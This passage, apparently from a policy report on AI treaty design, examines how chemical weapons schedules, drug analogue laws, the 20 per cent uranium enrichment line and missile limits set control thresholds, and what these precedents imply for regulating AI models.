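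Other industries obtained exemptions. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons, the carbon-hydrogen compounds found in oil and gas, do not have to declare them as unlisted organic chemicals. The early American analysis counted polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, in the unlisted category, but by 2006 the industry handbook described them as exempt. The exemption saves plastics makers a lot of paperwork and probably does little harm to security, since polymer plants are poorly suited to making nerve agents.

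### Flexible plants and the limits of the lists

Critics of this system have long said that inspectors concentrate on listed chemicals while the risk moves elsewhere. Many modern plants make small batches of different products and can switch between them quickly. A state could hide a weapons programme by using such a plant to make ordinary unlisted chemicals until it needed chemicals for weapons.

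The negotiators saw part of this problem. According to the industry handbook, unlisted organic chemicals are subject to declaration because of the equipment that makes them. The UK government (2016) likewise says these plants are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". But inspections of these plants began only in the fourth year after the treaty entered into force. During the first three years, the OPCW was to give priority to first visits to Schedule 2 sites.

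The thresholds are also a poor proxy for a plant's flexibility. A plant that makes half a million tonnes of urea fertiliser is far above the 200-tonne threshold, although its equipment is suited to little else. But a small drug manufacturer that makes 150 tonnes of assorted chemicals in easily adapted equipment does not have to declare its unlisted products, provided it makes no more than 30 tonnes of any chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

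Defenders of the lists rightly point out that even a flexible plant cannot make a known weapon such as sarin without the right ingredients, many of which are on the schedules. Inspectors who trace the listed precursors may find a hidden programme without visiting the plant. At Schedule 2 sites, they also check that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals are present, and they consider how easily the site could switch to making toxic chemicals when they decide how often to return.

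This reply is weaker for a new agent made from unlisted ingredients. The treaty's remaining safeguard is a challenge inspection, in which one member asks the OPCW to inspect any site in another member state, whatever chemicals it handles. But no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, probably because an accusation harms diplomatic relations and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. The critics are therefore right that routine inspection needs to give more weight to what a plant can do, especially as chemists develop agents outside the lists.

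### When sorting by two factors works

Sorting by hazard and commercial use works best when the most dangerous items have the smallest markets. Sarin had almost no commercial market, so states could restrict it tightly with little economic loss. The most capable frontier AI models are among the most commercially valuable, so a treaty that reserved only systems with "little or no" peaceful use would leave out the models that worry people most. The drafter has to set the line for reserved systems by hazard and accept that this will be expensive. Commercial use can still help determine how heavily to regulate work below that line, as it does for Schedules 2 and 3.

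The items also need to keep their properties after states have sorted them. Sarin is as poisonous now as it was in 1993, and chemical markets usually change slowly enough for a list to remain useful. But a developer can make an AI model much more capable through further training or better software around it, so the model might belong in a higher category within months of being sorted.

Quantity also has to be informative. Unlike a few tonnes of chlorine, a few tonnes of a rare precursor are suspicious. The size of an AI training run is some evidence of what the resulting model is like, but not of how many copies people later make or what they use them for.

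Finally, the lists need a broader ban to cover whatever they miss. The general purpose criterion provides one for chemicals, and it works because the danger depends largely on what the holder intends. A company that trains a model to find new medicines has a peaceful purpose, but it could still lose control of the model. If a drafter copied Article II word for word, almost every AI company would qualify for the exemption for peaceful purposes. The drafter can keep a broad ban with narrower lists for inspection, but the ban would have to depend on what a system can do as well as what its developer wants it for.

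## Writing entries that cover a family of variants

A list of named chemicals can include only those that somebody has already thought of. If it named only sarin, a weapons programme could change one small part of the molecule to get a chemical that was not on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore includes some generic entries, which describe the structure shared by a whole family of chemicals and so cover even members that nobody has ever made.

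OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) explains that some entries cover whole families because chemicals with similar structures might have similar effects. Structure is therefore a proxy for danger. It suits a list well because a chemist can identify it from a drawing before anyone has made or tested the chemical.

### Core, positions and limits

A generic entry specifies the core of the molecule that all members share, the positions where members may differ, and what each position may hold.

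The first entry on Schedule 1, which covers sarin and soman, has two variable positions. Both hold alkyl groups, which are fragments made only of carbon and hydrogen atoms joined by single bonds. One position may hold any alkyl group with up to ten carbon atoms, in a chain or a ring, and the other may hold only one of four small groups. Any compound with the right core and both groups within these limits is on Schedule 1, even if no one has drawn it before.

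OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) prints "e.g." before sarin and soman, so they only illustrate the entry. The entry for sulphur mustards also has a family name as its heading, but it lists nine chemicals without an "e.g.", so the natural reading is that it covers only those nine. A drafter should state whether a list is complete rather than rely on an abbreviation to show it.

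Some entries have two positions that share one set of permitted groups. Under a note at the head of the schedules, every combination is covered unless the treaty expressly exempts it. One Schedule 2 family has two interchangeable positions and four permitted groups, which gives ten combinations, four with the same group twice and six with two different groups. The treaty exempts two of the ten by name, both common industrial chemicals, and the other eight and their salts remain on the schedule.

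Another Schedule 2 entry is much broader, covering any chemical in which a phosphorus atom has one methyl, ethyl or propyl group attached and no other carbon atom attached directly. The rest of the molecule can be almost anything. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) shows that the drafters narrowed the entry by excluding everything already on Schedule 1, so that no chemical has two sets of duties, and by exempting the insecticide fonofos by name.

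Even careful entries can leave it unclear which variants they cover. Some include a chemical's salts, but the entries for BZ and the nitrogen mustards don't mention them. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has recommended treating a chemical and its protonated salts (those it forms with acids) alike. It has also advised that an entry should cover versions of a chemical made with different isotopes, and versions with the same bonds but a different arrangement in space. This advice is sensible, but it isn't treaty text, so a company that reads an entry literally could reach a different conclusion.

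### How many chemicals one entry covers

Suppose a treaty entry lists a family of compounds with three variable positions. The first can hold any of 4 groups, the second any of 20 and the third any of 50, so the entry covers 4 × 20 × 50 = 4,000 compounds. Allowing a fifth group in the first position would add 1,000. If the original entry also covered the salts that each compound forms with five common acids, it would cover 24,000 substances. An entry that names one compound covers only that compound, plus its salts if the text includes them.

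Real entries can cover more chemicals than they appear to, because carbon chains can branch in many ways. Ten carbon atoms can form 507 different alkyl groups without rings, and groups of one to ten carbon atoms total 879. The other position has four choices, so the first entry on Schedule 1 covers at least 3,516 chemicals, not counting those with rings.

The three schedules use generic entries to very different extents:

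| | Generic entries | Entries that list several named chemicals | Entries for one chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Schedule 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Schedule 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Commercial use probably explains this. A broad entry on Schedule 1 disrupts little trade, whereas a family entry on Schedule 3 would cover related products that companies also sell.

### Registry numbers and handbooks

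Customs officers work with trade names, customs codes and CAS numbers, and rarely see a structural drawing. The Chemical Abstracts Service assigns CAS numbers to individual substances, so a family of compounds has no single number, and a compound that nobody has described has none.

The OPCW therefore publishes a Handbook on Chemicals, which lists individual chemicals under the entries that cover them. According to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, the 2024 edition lists the 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. These include 84 that the 2019 amendment added to Schedule 1. If a chemical has no CAS number, the OPCW gives it a key of its own.

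The declared chemicals make up about 6 per cent of the 35,942 scheduled chemicals in a larger online database. Even this database is incomplete. OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database 2022* (2022), an earlier version, explains that the families make an exhaustive list impossible.

An officer who searches for a chemical's CAS number and finds a match knows that the chemical is on a schedule. If there is no match, a generic entry may still cover the chemical, and somebody therefore has to compare its structure with those entries. For this reason, the Scientific Advisory Board has warned against relying on CAS numbers alone. Software can do some of the comparison, because chemists can write a structure as a line of text that a program checks against each entry. But the officer first needs the structure, which the shipping papers may not give.

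Shorter guides cover most everyday cases. OPCW's *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals 2022* lists 49 chemicals from Schedules 2 and 3, based on declarations up to 2014, with their customs codes. In the European Union, JRC's *Export Control Handbook for Chemicals (2023 edition)* matches around 2,000 chemicals covered by EU rules or the convention to their CAS numbers and customs codes. These guides help an honest exporter of a common product but are much less useful to an officer who suspects that someone has disguised an unusual one.

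A generic entry may take up three lines, but people can apply it only if an institution keeps a database up to date, answers questions and trains officials. Anyone who writes such an entry should budget for this work. Shortly before the 2019 additions took effect, the OPCW issued drawings of the new structures to help states apply them (OPCW, 2020).

### What the original schedules missed

A generic entry covers new variations on a core structure that its drafters had in mind. It does not cover chemicals with a different core, and the original Schedule 1 had a large gap of this kind.

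Novichok is a collective name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Like sarin, they are organophosphorus compounds, but none of the original schedule entries described their structures. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not ask to have them listed, because they feared exposing intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon.

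Secrecy of this kind is a problem for any published list, because each entry shows the people it is meant to stop what to look at. A generic entry reveals somewhat less than a named chemical because it does not show which members of the family matter most, but it still reveals the core they share.

In 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England. The attack was illegal under the general purpose criterion, even though the agent was not on any schedule. The gap did affect declarations and inspections. For example, a laboratory that made a small stock of the agent to test protective equipment did not have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

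The 2019 amendment added four entries:

| Entry | Type of wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Generic | A family of Novichok agents |
| 14 | Generic | A second Novichok family, which reportedly includes the agent used in Salisbury |
| 15 | One named chemical | A single Novichok agent |
| 16 | Generic | Two groups of carbamates, a different class of nerve agent |

The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) counts these as three new families and a single chemical, while Costanzi and Koblentz treat the two groups of carbamates as separate families.

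Entries 13 and 14 are far broader than the older ones. The entry for sarin limits one of its two variable positions to four small groups. Entries 13 and 14 have four variable positions each, and all of them may hold groups of up to ten carbon atoms. Even excluding rings and salts, entry 13 covers more than 100 billion structures. Almost none of these will ever be made, and nobody could test them all. This breadth burdens industry very little, because the Scientific Advisory Board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichok agents.

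Entry 15, by contrast, gives one full chemical name with no variable positions, so a company can check it with a single CAS number. But a chemical with any other structure is outside the entry, however slight the difference. The mixture of wide and narrow wording seems to come more from the negotiations, in which states adopted two separate proposals, than from any principle about when an entry should cover a family.

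The carbamates show the limits of sorting chemicals by structure. They interfere with the same enzyme as sarin, but they are not organophosphorus compounds, so no reasonable widening of the sarin entry would have covered them. A rule based on that effect would have covered both classes, but applying it to a new chemical would require laboratory tests rather than just a drawing of its structure.

### Similarity and class-wide control in drug law

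Drug regulators have more experience with deliberate evasion. Sellers of synthetic drugs used to alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result until officials listed it, then alter it again. American law has responded in two ways.

The older method relies on similarity. Under the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, prosecutors can treat an unlisted substance sold for human consumption as if it were in Schedule I, the strictest American drug category. (This is unrelated to the convention's Schedule 1.) Its structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest categories. Most courts also require that the substance have a similar or stronger effect, or that the seller claim or intend that it does. The Act doesn't specify a core structure or variable positions, so a jury decides whether two molecules are similar enough, usually after hearing chemists from both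 sides.

The newer method is a generic entry, which Britain has used for some drugs since 1977. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) placed substances related to fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, under emergency control as a class in February 2018. Congress made the class-wide control permanent in July 2025.

The U.S. Congress's *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) defines a class of substances that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five listed kinds of change. One kind replaces a particular ring in the molecule with another ring of a stated type, and another replaces one side group with a different side group of the same type. The law excludes substances already controlled elsewhere, much as the open-ended Schedule 2 entry excludes Schedule 1 chemicals.

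The Attorney General may publish a list of known members, but *HALT Fentanyl Act explained* (2025) notes that a substance that meets the definition is covered even if it isn't listed. The list therefore has the same role as the OPCW's handbook. The American entry is stricter about mixtures. It applies to a preparation that contains "any quantity" of a covered substance (Congressional Record, 2025), while the convention generally exempts low concentrations of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals.

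### The objection that similarity is vague

Critics of analogue laws argue that nobody can know in advance what "substantially similar" means. Two molecules can look alike on paper but differ at the one point that determines their effect in the body, and chemists have no agreed measure of similarity. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado refused to apply the Analogue Act to one drug, partly because the expert witnesses could not agree whether it was similar to a listed drug.

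The usual defence of the analogue law is that prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that they must show either that the defendant knew the substance was illegal or that he knew the features that made it an analogue. This protects someone who sells a product without knowing either, but not a chemist who knows the structure, wants to obey the law and cannot find out which substances it covers.

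The objection about vagueness has much less force against generic entries. Most people can't understand the fentanyl definition, but two chemists who apply it to the same molecule should usually agree. The Chemical Weapons Convention does include a test of similarity in its guidelines for Schedule 1, but that test is for the states that write the list, not for companies. A ban on AI models "substantially similar" to a prohibited one would leave developers unsure which models it covered. Listing AI techniques by family would help only if each family had a core that inspectors could recognise.

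### The objection that classes burden research

A precisely defined class can still be too broad. The fentanyl class includes substances that nobody has tested, and scientists have objected that some may be harmless or even useful, perhaps as treatments for overdose. To test these substances, researchers must first meet the requirements for a Schedule I drug, such as registration and secure storage. Some will choose an easier subject, so the evidence that would justify removing a substance from the class may never be gathered.

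Congress addressed part of this objection in the same law. According to LexBlog, the law simplified registration for scientists who already hold a licence for drugs in the two strictest categories and whose work has certain federal funding or is part of an approved drug investigation. It also made it easier for the staff of a research institution to take part. The class entry allows specific exemptions, so a substance that proves harmless can be removed from the class.

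These changes help established laboratories more than small companies without a licence or federal money. Researchers also still have to study a substance under the strict rules before it can be exempted. Supporters of the class can fairly reply that listing substances one at a time was worse, because officials who do so usually act only after people have died.

The convention avoids much of this conflict because laboratories do not have to declare the small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals they make for research. Even a family with billions of possible members therefore places little burden on ordinary chemists. The American class has no such allowance, so its width matters more. The safe width of an entry depends on what happens to the people it covers by mistake. For reserved AI, the consequence is a complete ban, so a wide family would need either a small-scale research allowance or a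 quick way to exempt members that turn out to be harmless.

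## Drawing a line on one physical quantity: the 20 per cent enrichment level

Uranium is much easier to classify than nerve agents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sorts it by one number, the percentage of uranium-235, which a laboratory can measure in a small sample. The 20 per cent line between low-enriched uranium (LEU) and highly enriched uranium (HEU) goes back to an American memorandum of 1954. The original rule also limited how much uranium each country could hold, but that limit soon disappeared.

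### The Hafstad memorandum

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, under a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The following August his National Security Council recommended helping them build research reactors and supplying the fuel, so long as it was "of less than weapons grade". The term had no official definition. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (2016), describe how Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, tried to settle on one. He was in much the same position as someone drafting an AI treaty today, who has an agreed phrase but no number to define it.

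Hafstad had advice from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that uranium at 10 per cent was "not suitable for any practical weapon". The same advice came with a warning that "no definite upper limit can be set", so the physics gave him a range to choose from and no sharp boundary. He recommended treating the range in two parts:

- Uranium enriched up to 10 per cent would not count as weapons quality in any amount.
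- Uranium between 10 and 20 per cent would not count as significant for weapons, provided that no country held more than a set quantity. The quantity shrank as enrichment rose, and at 20 per cent it was about 31 kilograms.

Hafstad thought that using uranium at 20 per cent in a weapon would "require the utmost ingenuity", and he relied on the holding limit to deal with the remaining risk. The principle was that no foreign country should receive enough material for one weapon.

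Hafstad considered 10 per cent safe without any limit on holdings, but he went higher to improve reactor performance. American research reactors ran on weapon-grade fuel, which the United States would not export. A reactor using 20 per cent fuel would need only about 20 to 25 per cent more uranium-235 than those reactors, and Hafstad expected no "large sacrifice in cost or usefulness". The government also had a commercial reason to supply fuel that worked well, because it hoped that countries that bought American research reactors would later buy American power reactors.

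The 20 per cent figure was therefore a compromise between security and usefulness, like the decision to put thiodiglycol on Schedule 2. The figure made sense only together with the limit on quantity.

### How the holding limit disappeared

Hafstad suggested setting aside 100 kilograms of uranium-235 for foreign reactors and thought this would supply "three to perhaps fifty" of them. He assumed that most customers would want very small reactors and that most of the fuel could be enriched to 10 per cent or less.

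Customers wanted larger reactors and better fuel. Brown and Glaser note that several early exports were 5-megawatt reactors, each with 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent in its core. A single reactor could therefore take up nearly the whole national limit. If its core held 25 kilograms and the used fuel stayed on site, the first 7 kilograms of replacement fuel would put the country over the limit. Germany and Japan, which were building more than one facility, would have exceeded it quickly.

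In 1958 the United States gave up the 20 per cent ceiling as well and began to export weapon-grade fuel. Hafstad's method would have allowed each country too little of this fuel to run a research reactor of a useful size, so officials stopped applying it. Most of the reactors already abroad switched from LEU to HEU. American exports of HEU for research reactors reached almost 2.7 tonnes in 1967 alone, and by 1978 the total was almost 18 tonnes.

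The ceiling returned because of worries about proliferation. In 1978 the United States started a programme to develop LEU fuels that could replace HEU in research reactors. Two years later the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study led by the IAEA, recommended reducing enrichment "preferably to 20% or less" and called that level a "fully adequate isotopic barrier". By then nobody was considering a limit on quantity, and the assurance covered any amount, whereas Hafstad's cautious judgement had covered only 31 kilograms.

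The ceiling could return after twenty years because it was easy to remember and fuel makers could design fuel to meet it. The holding limit depended on a forecast of what customers would buy, and it failed as soon as the forecast proved wrong. It also had no legal protection, because it came from an internal memorandum that the American government could ignore without approval from anyone. A treaty that needs two limits should put both in the same provision, so that states cannot quietly drop one.

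### What follows from crossing the line

The IAEA classes HEU as direct-use material, meaning that someone could use it in a nuclear explosive without enriching it further or turning it into another element in a reactor. It classes LEU, natural uranium and depleted uranium as indirect-use material. Brown and Glaser point out that this classification doesn't quite fit Hafstad's analysis, which treated uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent as a smaller risk, but still a risk.

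The category determines how closely inspectors look. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has published a version of the IAEA glossary with the values for uranium.

| | LEU | HEU |
|---|---|---|
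| Share of uranium-235 | Below 20 per cent | 20 per cent or more |
| IAEA category | Indirect-use | Direct-use |
| Significant quantity | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Inspectors aim to verify it | About once a year | Every month |

A very small change in enrichment can therefore make a large difference to how uranium is counted and inspected. A store of 300 kilograms of uranium at 19.75 per cent contains 59 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 0.8 of a significant quantity. At 20 per cent, the same store contains 60 kilograms, or 2.4 significant quantities, and inspectors should see it every month. Fuel makers usually work to 19.75 per cent to leave a small margin for error.

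The IAEA (2025) defines HEU as uranium enriched to 20 per cent "and higher", while the 1980 evaluation recommended fuel at "20% or less", so uranium at exactly 20 per cent was both acceptable fuel and HEU. This overlap has had little practical effect because fuel is customarily enriched to 19.75 per cent.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that a significant quantity is a figure for planning inspections and includes unavoidable processing losses, so it is not the least material that a bomb needs, although people often describe it that way. The IAEA has kept the uranium values since its first safeguards glossary in 1980. Moore explains that they are hard to change because halving one would require the IAEA to inspect roughly twice as often, and its members, who already fund it poorly, would have to pay. The US Department of Energy's figure for plutonium is half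 the IAEA's, which suggests that the choice depends on what an institution assumes about an adversary, and perhaps on what it can afford.

An AI treaty could have the same difficulty. If lowering the threshold brings more companies under inspection but the inspectorate's budget stays the same, officials will have a reason unrelated to danger to resist the change.

### Separative work

Enriching uranium to 20 per cent uranium-235 takes nearly all the effort needed to make it pure uranium-235, though it is only a fifth of the way there by percentage.

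Specialists measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called feed, and divides it into an enriched product and a depleted waste, called tails. The separative work for a given job is:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are their fractions of uranium-235. V is a function that measures how thoroughly the two isotopes are sorted:

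V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The value function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. Because no uranium is lost in the process, the feed mass is F = P × (p − t) / (f − t) and the tails mass is T = F − P.

A plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves tails of 0.3 per cent needs about 193 separative work units (SWU) to produce one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It has done about 128 of those units when the uranium reaches 4 per cent, which is in the usual range for power reactors, and about 174 when it reaches 20 per cent.

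| Enrichment reached | Share of the work towards 90 per cent already done |
|---|---|
| 3.67 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 98 per cent |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because there is more uranium to process at that stage. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium. Only 24 kilograms are left at 4 per cent enrichment, and fewer than 5 at 20 per cent.

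Some accounts say that about three quarters of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 4 per cent. That is correct if the later stage leaves its tails at the natural concentration and the plant reuses them as feed. With 0.3 per cent tails throughout, the figure is two thirds. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), uses a target of 93 per cent and gets similar results, with 71 per cent of the work done at 5 per cent enrichment and 97 per cent done at 60 per cent enrichment.

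### Why the line needs other limits

A country can stay below 20 per cent and still be close to having weapon-grade uranium. How long it would take to get there depends on how much enrichment work remains and how fast its plants can do it. Suppose its stock of LEU needs another 1,200 SWU to reach 90 per cent. Starting from the same enrichment level, a plant that can do 1,200 SWU a year would take a year, and a plant ten times as large would take about five weeks.

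The size of the stock matters too. A country that runs out of 4 per cent uranium has to start again with natural uranium, which takes about three times as much work for each kilogram of final product. A rule meant to give other states time to react therefore has to limit enrichment level, stocks and capacity together.

Civilian need is a poor guide to how much enrichment capacity a country should have. Holdren calculates that fuelling a large power reactor takes about 146,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, and that an enrichment plant with that capacity could instead enrich enough uranium for more than a dozen weapons. He puts Iran's capacity before June 2025 at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. This was too little to fuel its one power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel, but enough for several weapons a year. A test of quantity like the one in the general purpose criterion wouldn't help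 much here, because fuelling a reactor takes more capacity than making a few weapons.

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union in July 2015, set direct limits on Iran's uranium enrichment. For fifteen years Iran was to enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. For ten years it was to enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type.

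The enrichment limit alone would have achieved little, since 64 per cent of the work is already done by the time uranium reaches 3.67 per cent. But 300 kilograms of the compound contain only about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, a tenth of the significant quantity for LEU, so Iran would have had to do most of the work from natural uranium. With so few centrifuges, that would have been slow. The Obama administration estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

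The agreement also gave inspectors ways to check each limit. According to an earlier IAEA report (2025), inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow daily on request, and they monitored stored centrifuges to make sure that Iran used them only as spares. They also counted uranium still inside the enrichment plants towards the stock, so Iran could not keep its total down by leaving material in the machines.

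The agreement did not last long enough to show whether the limits would have worked for fifteen years. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors monitored Iran's compliance from January 2016. The United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later and stopped observing them altogether in February 2021.

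### Iran's 60 per cent stock

Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. It also had 6,024.4 kilograms at up to 5 per cent, along with smaller amounts at up to 2 and up to 20 per cent.

The 60 per cent stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The 5 per cent stock is nearly fourteen times as heavy but amounts to at most four. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, similarly said in PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* that the 60 per cent stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs, though he added that this did not mean Iran had any.

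When Iran enriched uranium from 20 to 60 per cent, it did about three quarters of the work needed to get from 20 to 90 per cent. The uranium stayed in the same safeguards category, highly enriched uranium (HEU), which covers everything from 20 per cent upwards. A second line at, say, 50 per cent might have marked the change, but inspectors were already supposed to check all HEU monthly, and it is hard to see what stricter inspection would have added. A higher line would be more useful in a treaty that attached a different duty to it, such as a ban.

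Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack before the fighting ended on 24 June. Inspectors have not seen Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent since. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) noted, five months into this gap, that the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

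In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not give the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi wrote that the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. In September, the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported.

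The IAEA doesn't know Iran's enrichment capacity either. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the November report as saying that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The IAEA had already lost track of Iran's centrifuge production after Iran removed monitoring equipment in June 2022. With both the stock and the capacity uncertain, nobody can calculate from public information how long Iran would need, a conclusion Holdren also reached in May.

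Governments disagree about whether full inspections or an end to attacks on Iran should come first. The United States, France, Germany and Britain told the IAEA's board on 19 November that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. A day earlier, Iran, Russia and China had told the board that full inspections depend on an end to attacks and threats (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated on 29 November that the IAEA cannot demand access while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

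It is unfair to blame the 20 per cent line for this. Inspectors used it to identify which material to watch most closely, and it served that purpose until they lost access. A line at 10 or 15 per cent would have worked no better. The separate limits of 2015 had held Iran back, but they depended on a political bargain that both sides eventually left.

### Fuel at just under 20 per cent

Iran tests what happens when a state goes far above the line. A newer dispute concerns fuel that stays just below it.

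Most power reactors today use fuel enriched to less than 5 per cent. Many designs for smaller, advanced reactors need fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). This fuel lets designers build compact reactors that run longer between refuellings. HALEU is legally low-enriched uranium, with the same category and the same significant quantity as ordinary reactor fuel.

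Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20 per cent, so HALEU is more dangerous than its category implies. They proposed lowering the limit for civilian fuel to 10 or 12 per cent. Hafstad had considered uranium enriched to 10 per cent safe in any quantity seventy years earlier. The Union of Concerned Scientists, where Lyman works, warned in *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) against making HALEU a standard fuel without restrictions based on a government security review.

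The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 nuclear scientists and engineers, opposed the proposal in an open letter to the journal. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the technical argument unconvincing. They also argued that a limit should be chosen by comparing risks and benefits, and that a lower one would do real harm to nuclear technology.

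The history gives each side some support. Kemp and colleagues are right that the 20 per cent line was never based on a finding that everything below it is harmless. Hafstad accepted that level on condition that no country held much of the material, and would have allowed a whole country only 31 kilograms at 20 per cent. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) reports that the new reactor projects need from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes. Even the smallest of these amounts is several times Hafstad's limit.

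Cosgrove and Read are right that someone has to weigh the benefits, because Hafstad arrived at 20 per cent by doing so. But he was considering small amounts of fuel for a few research reactors. His answer cannot settle the question for a power industry that handles tonnes, so the comparison has to be redone for the quantities now planned.

Moving the line would be expensive. A tonne of fuel at 19.75 per cent contains 197.5 kilograms of uranium-235, which now counts as 2.6 significant quantities. If the IAEA lowered the line to 10 per cent and kept the present significant quantities, the same fuel would count as 7.9 and need checking every month. Companies that had designed reactors around this fuel would have to redesign them or accept much closer supervision. Governments would also have to revise every law and contract that contains the 20 per cent figure.

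Lyman's more modest proposal is to set a Category I quantity for HALEU, the amount at which the strictest protection against theft applies. This would leave the 20 per cent line where it is and add a rule for large holdings of material enriched to just below it. The rule would restore something like Hafstad's second condition, although Hafstad wanted to cap each country's holdings rather than set a threshold for security. Lyman's proposal seems a better first step than moving the line, because it puts the burden on the sites with the most material.

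The American government has treated the matter as open. According to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, announced in January 2025 that it was planning to commission a study from the National Academies. IPFM is a group of independent nuclear experts, and one of its founders co-wrote the *Science* article. Hruby named the reactor type, enrichment level, quantity and form of the fuel as important factors in the risk, but only the enrichment level determines whether uranium is LEU or HEU.

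### Why the line has lasted

The most practical reason for drawing the line on enrichment is that inspectors can measure it without relying on the operator's word or records. A mass spectrometer gives the ratio of the two isotopes in a sample, and microscopic dust can be enough. In early 2023 the IAEA reported that it had found particles at Fordow enriched to 83.7 per cent, well above the 60 per cent Iran had declared. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations.

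Enrichment also stays the same until somebody processes the uranium. Better centrifuges have shortened the time needed to enrich uranium past 20 per cent, but they have not made uranium below that level more dangerous in itself. Better methods, by contrast, can make an AI model more capable for the same training compute. Physics explains why some line belongs in this region, but not the exact figure. Hafstad chose 20 per cent partly because reactors ran well on it, and it is a convenient round number.

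Once many institutions had adopted the 20 per cent figure, each had a reason to keep it. The IAEA uses it in its safeguards, American law repeats it in *22 U.S.C. § 6324*, and fuel makers and reactor designers plan around it. A government that wanted a different number would have to persuade all of them and would probably reopen arguments that others would rather avoid. This helps keep the rule predictable, but it also makes the number harder to correct if it has become wrong.

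Finally, crossing the line has fairly mild consequences for states. A state that crosses it gets more frequent inspections and awkward questions, and between 1958 and 1978 the country that had drawn the line exported tonnes of material above it. States have therefore had little reason to dispute the threshold. They would have a much stronger reason to dispute one that closed a whole field of work to everyone but the consortium, even if inspectors could measure it just as well.

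## Drawing a line on two performance figures: missile range and payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) draws its main line at a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres, because a missile's danger depends on both what it can carry and how far. American officials chose these limits with simple nuclear warheads in mind. Some makers have since designed missiles to fall just below the limits, and large surveillance drones now exceed them.

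### Category I

MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) divides controlled items into two categories. Category I is the more sensitive and includes:

- complete systems that meet both figures, including ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, drones, space launchers and the research rockets known as sounding rockets;
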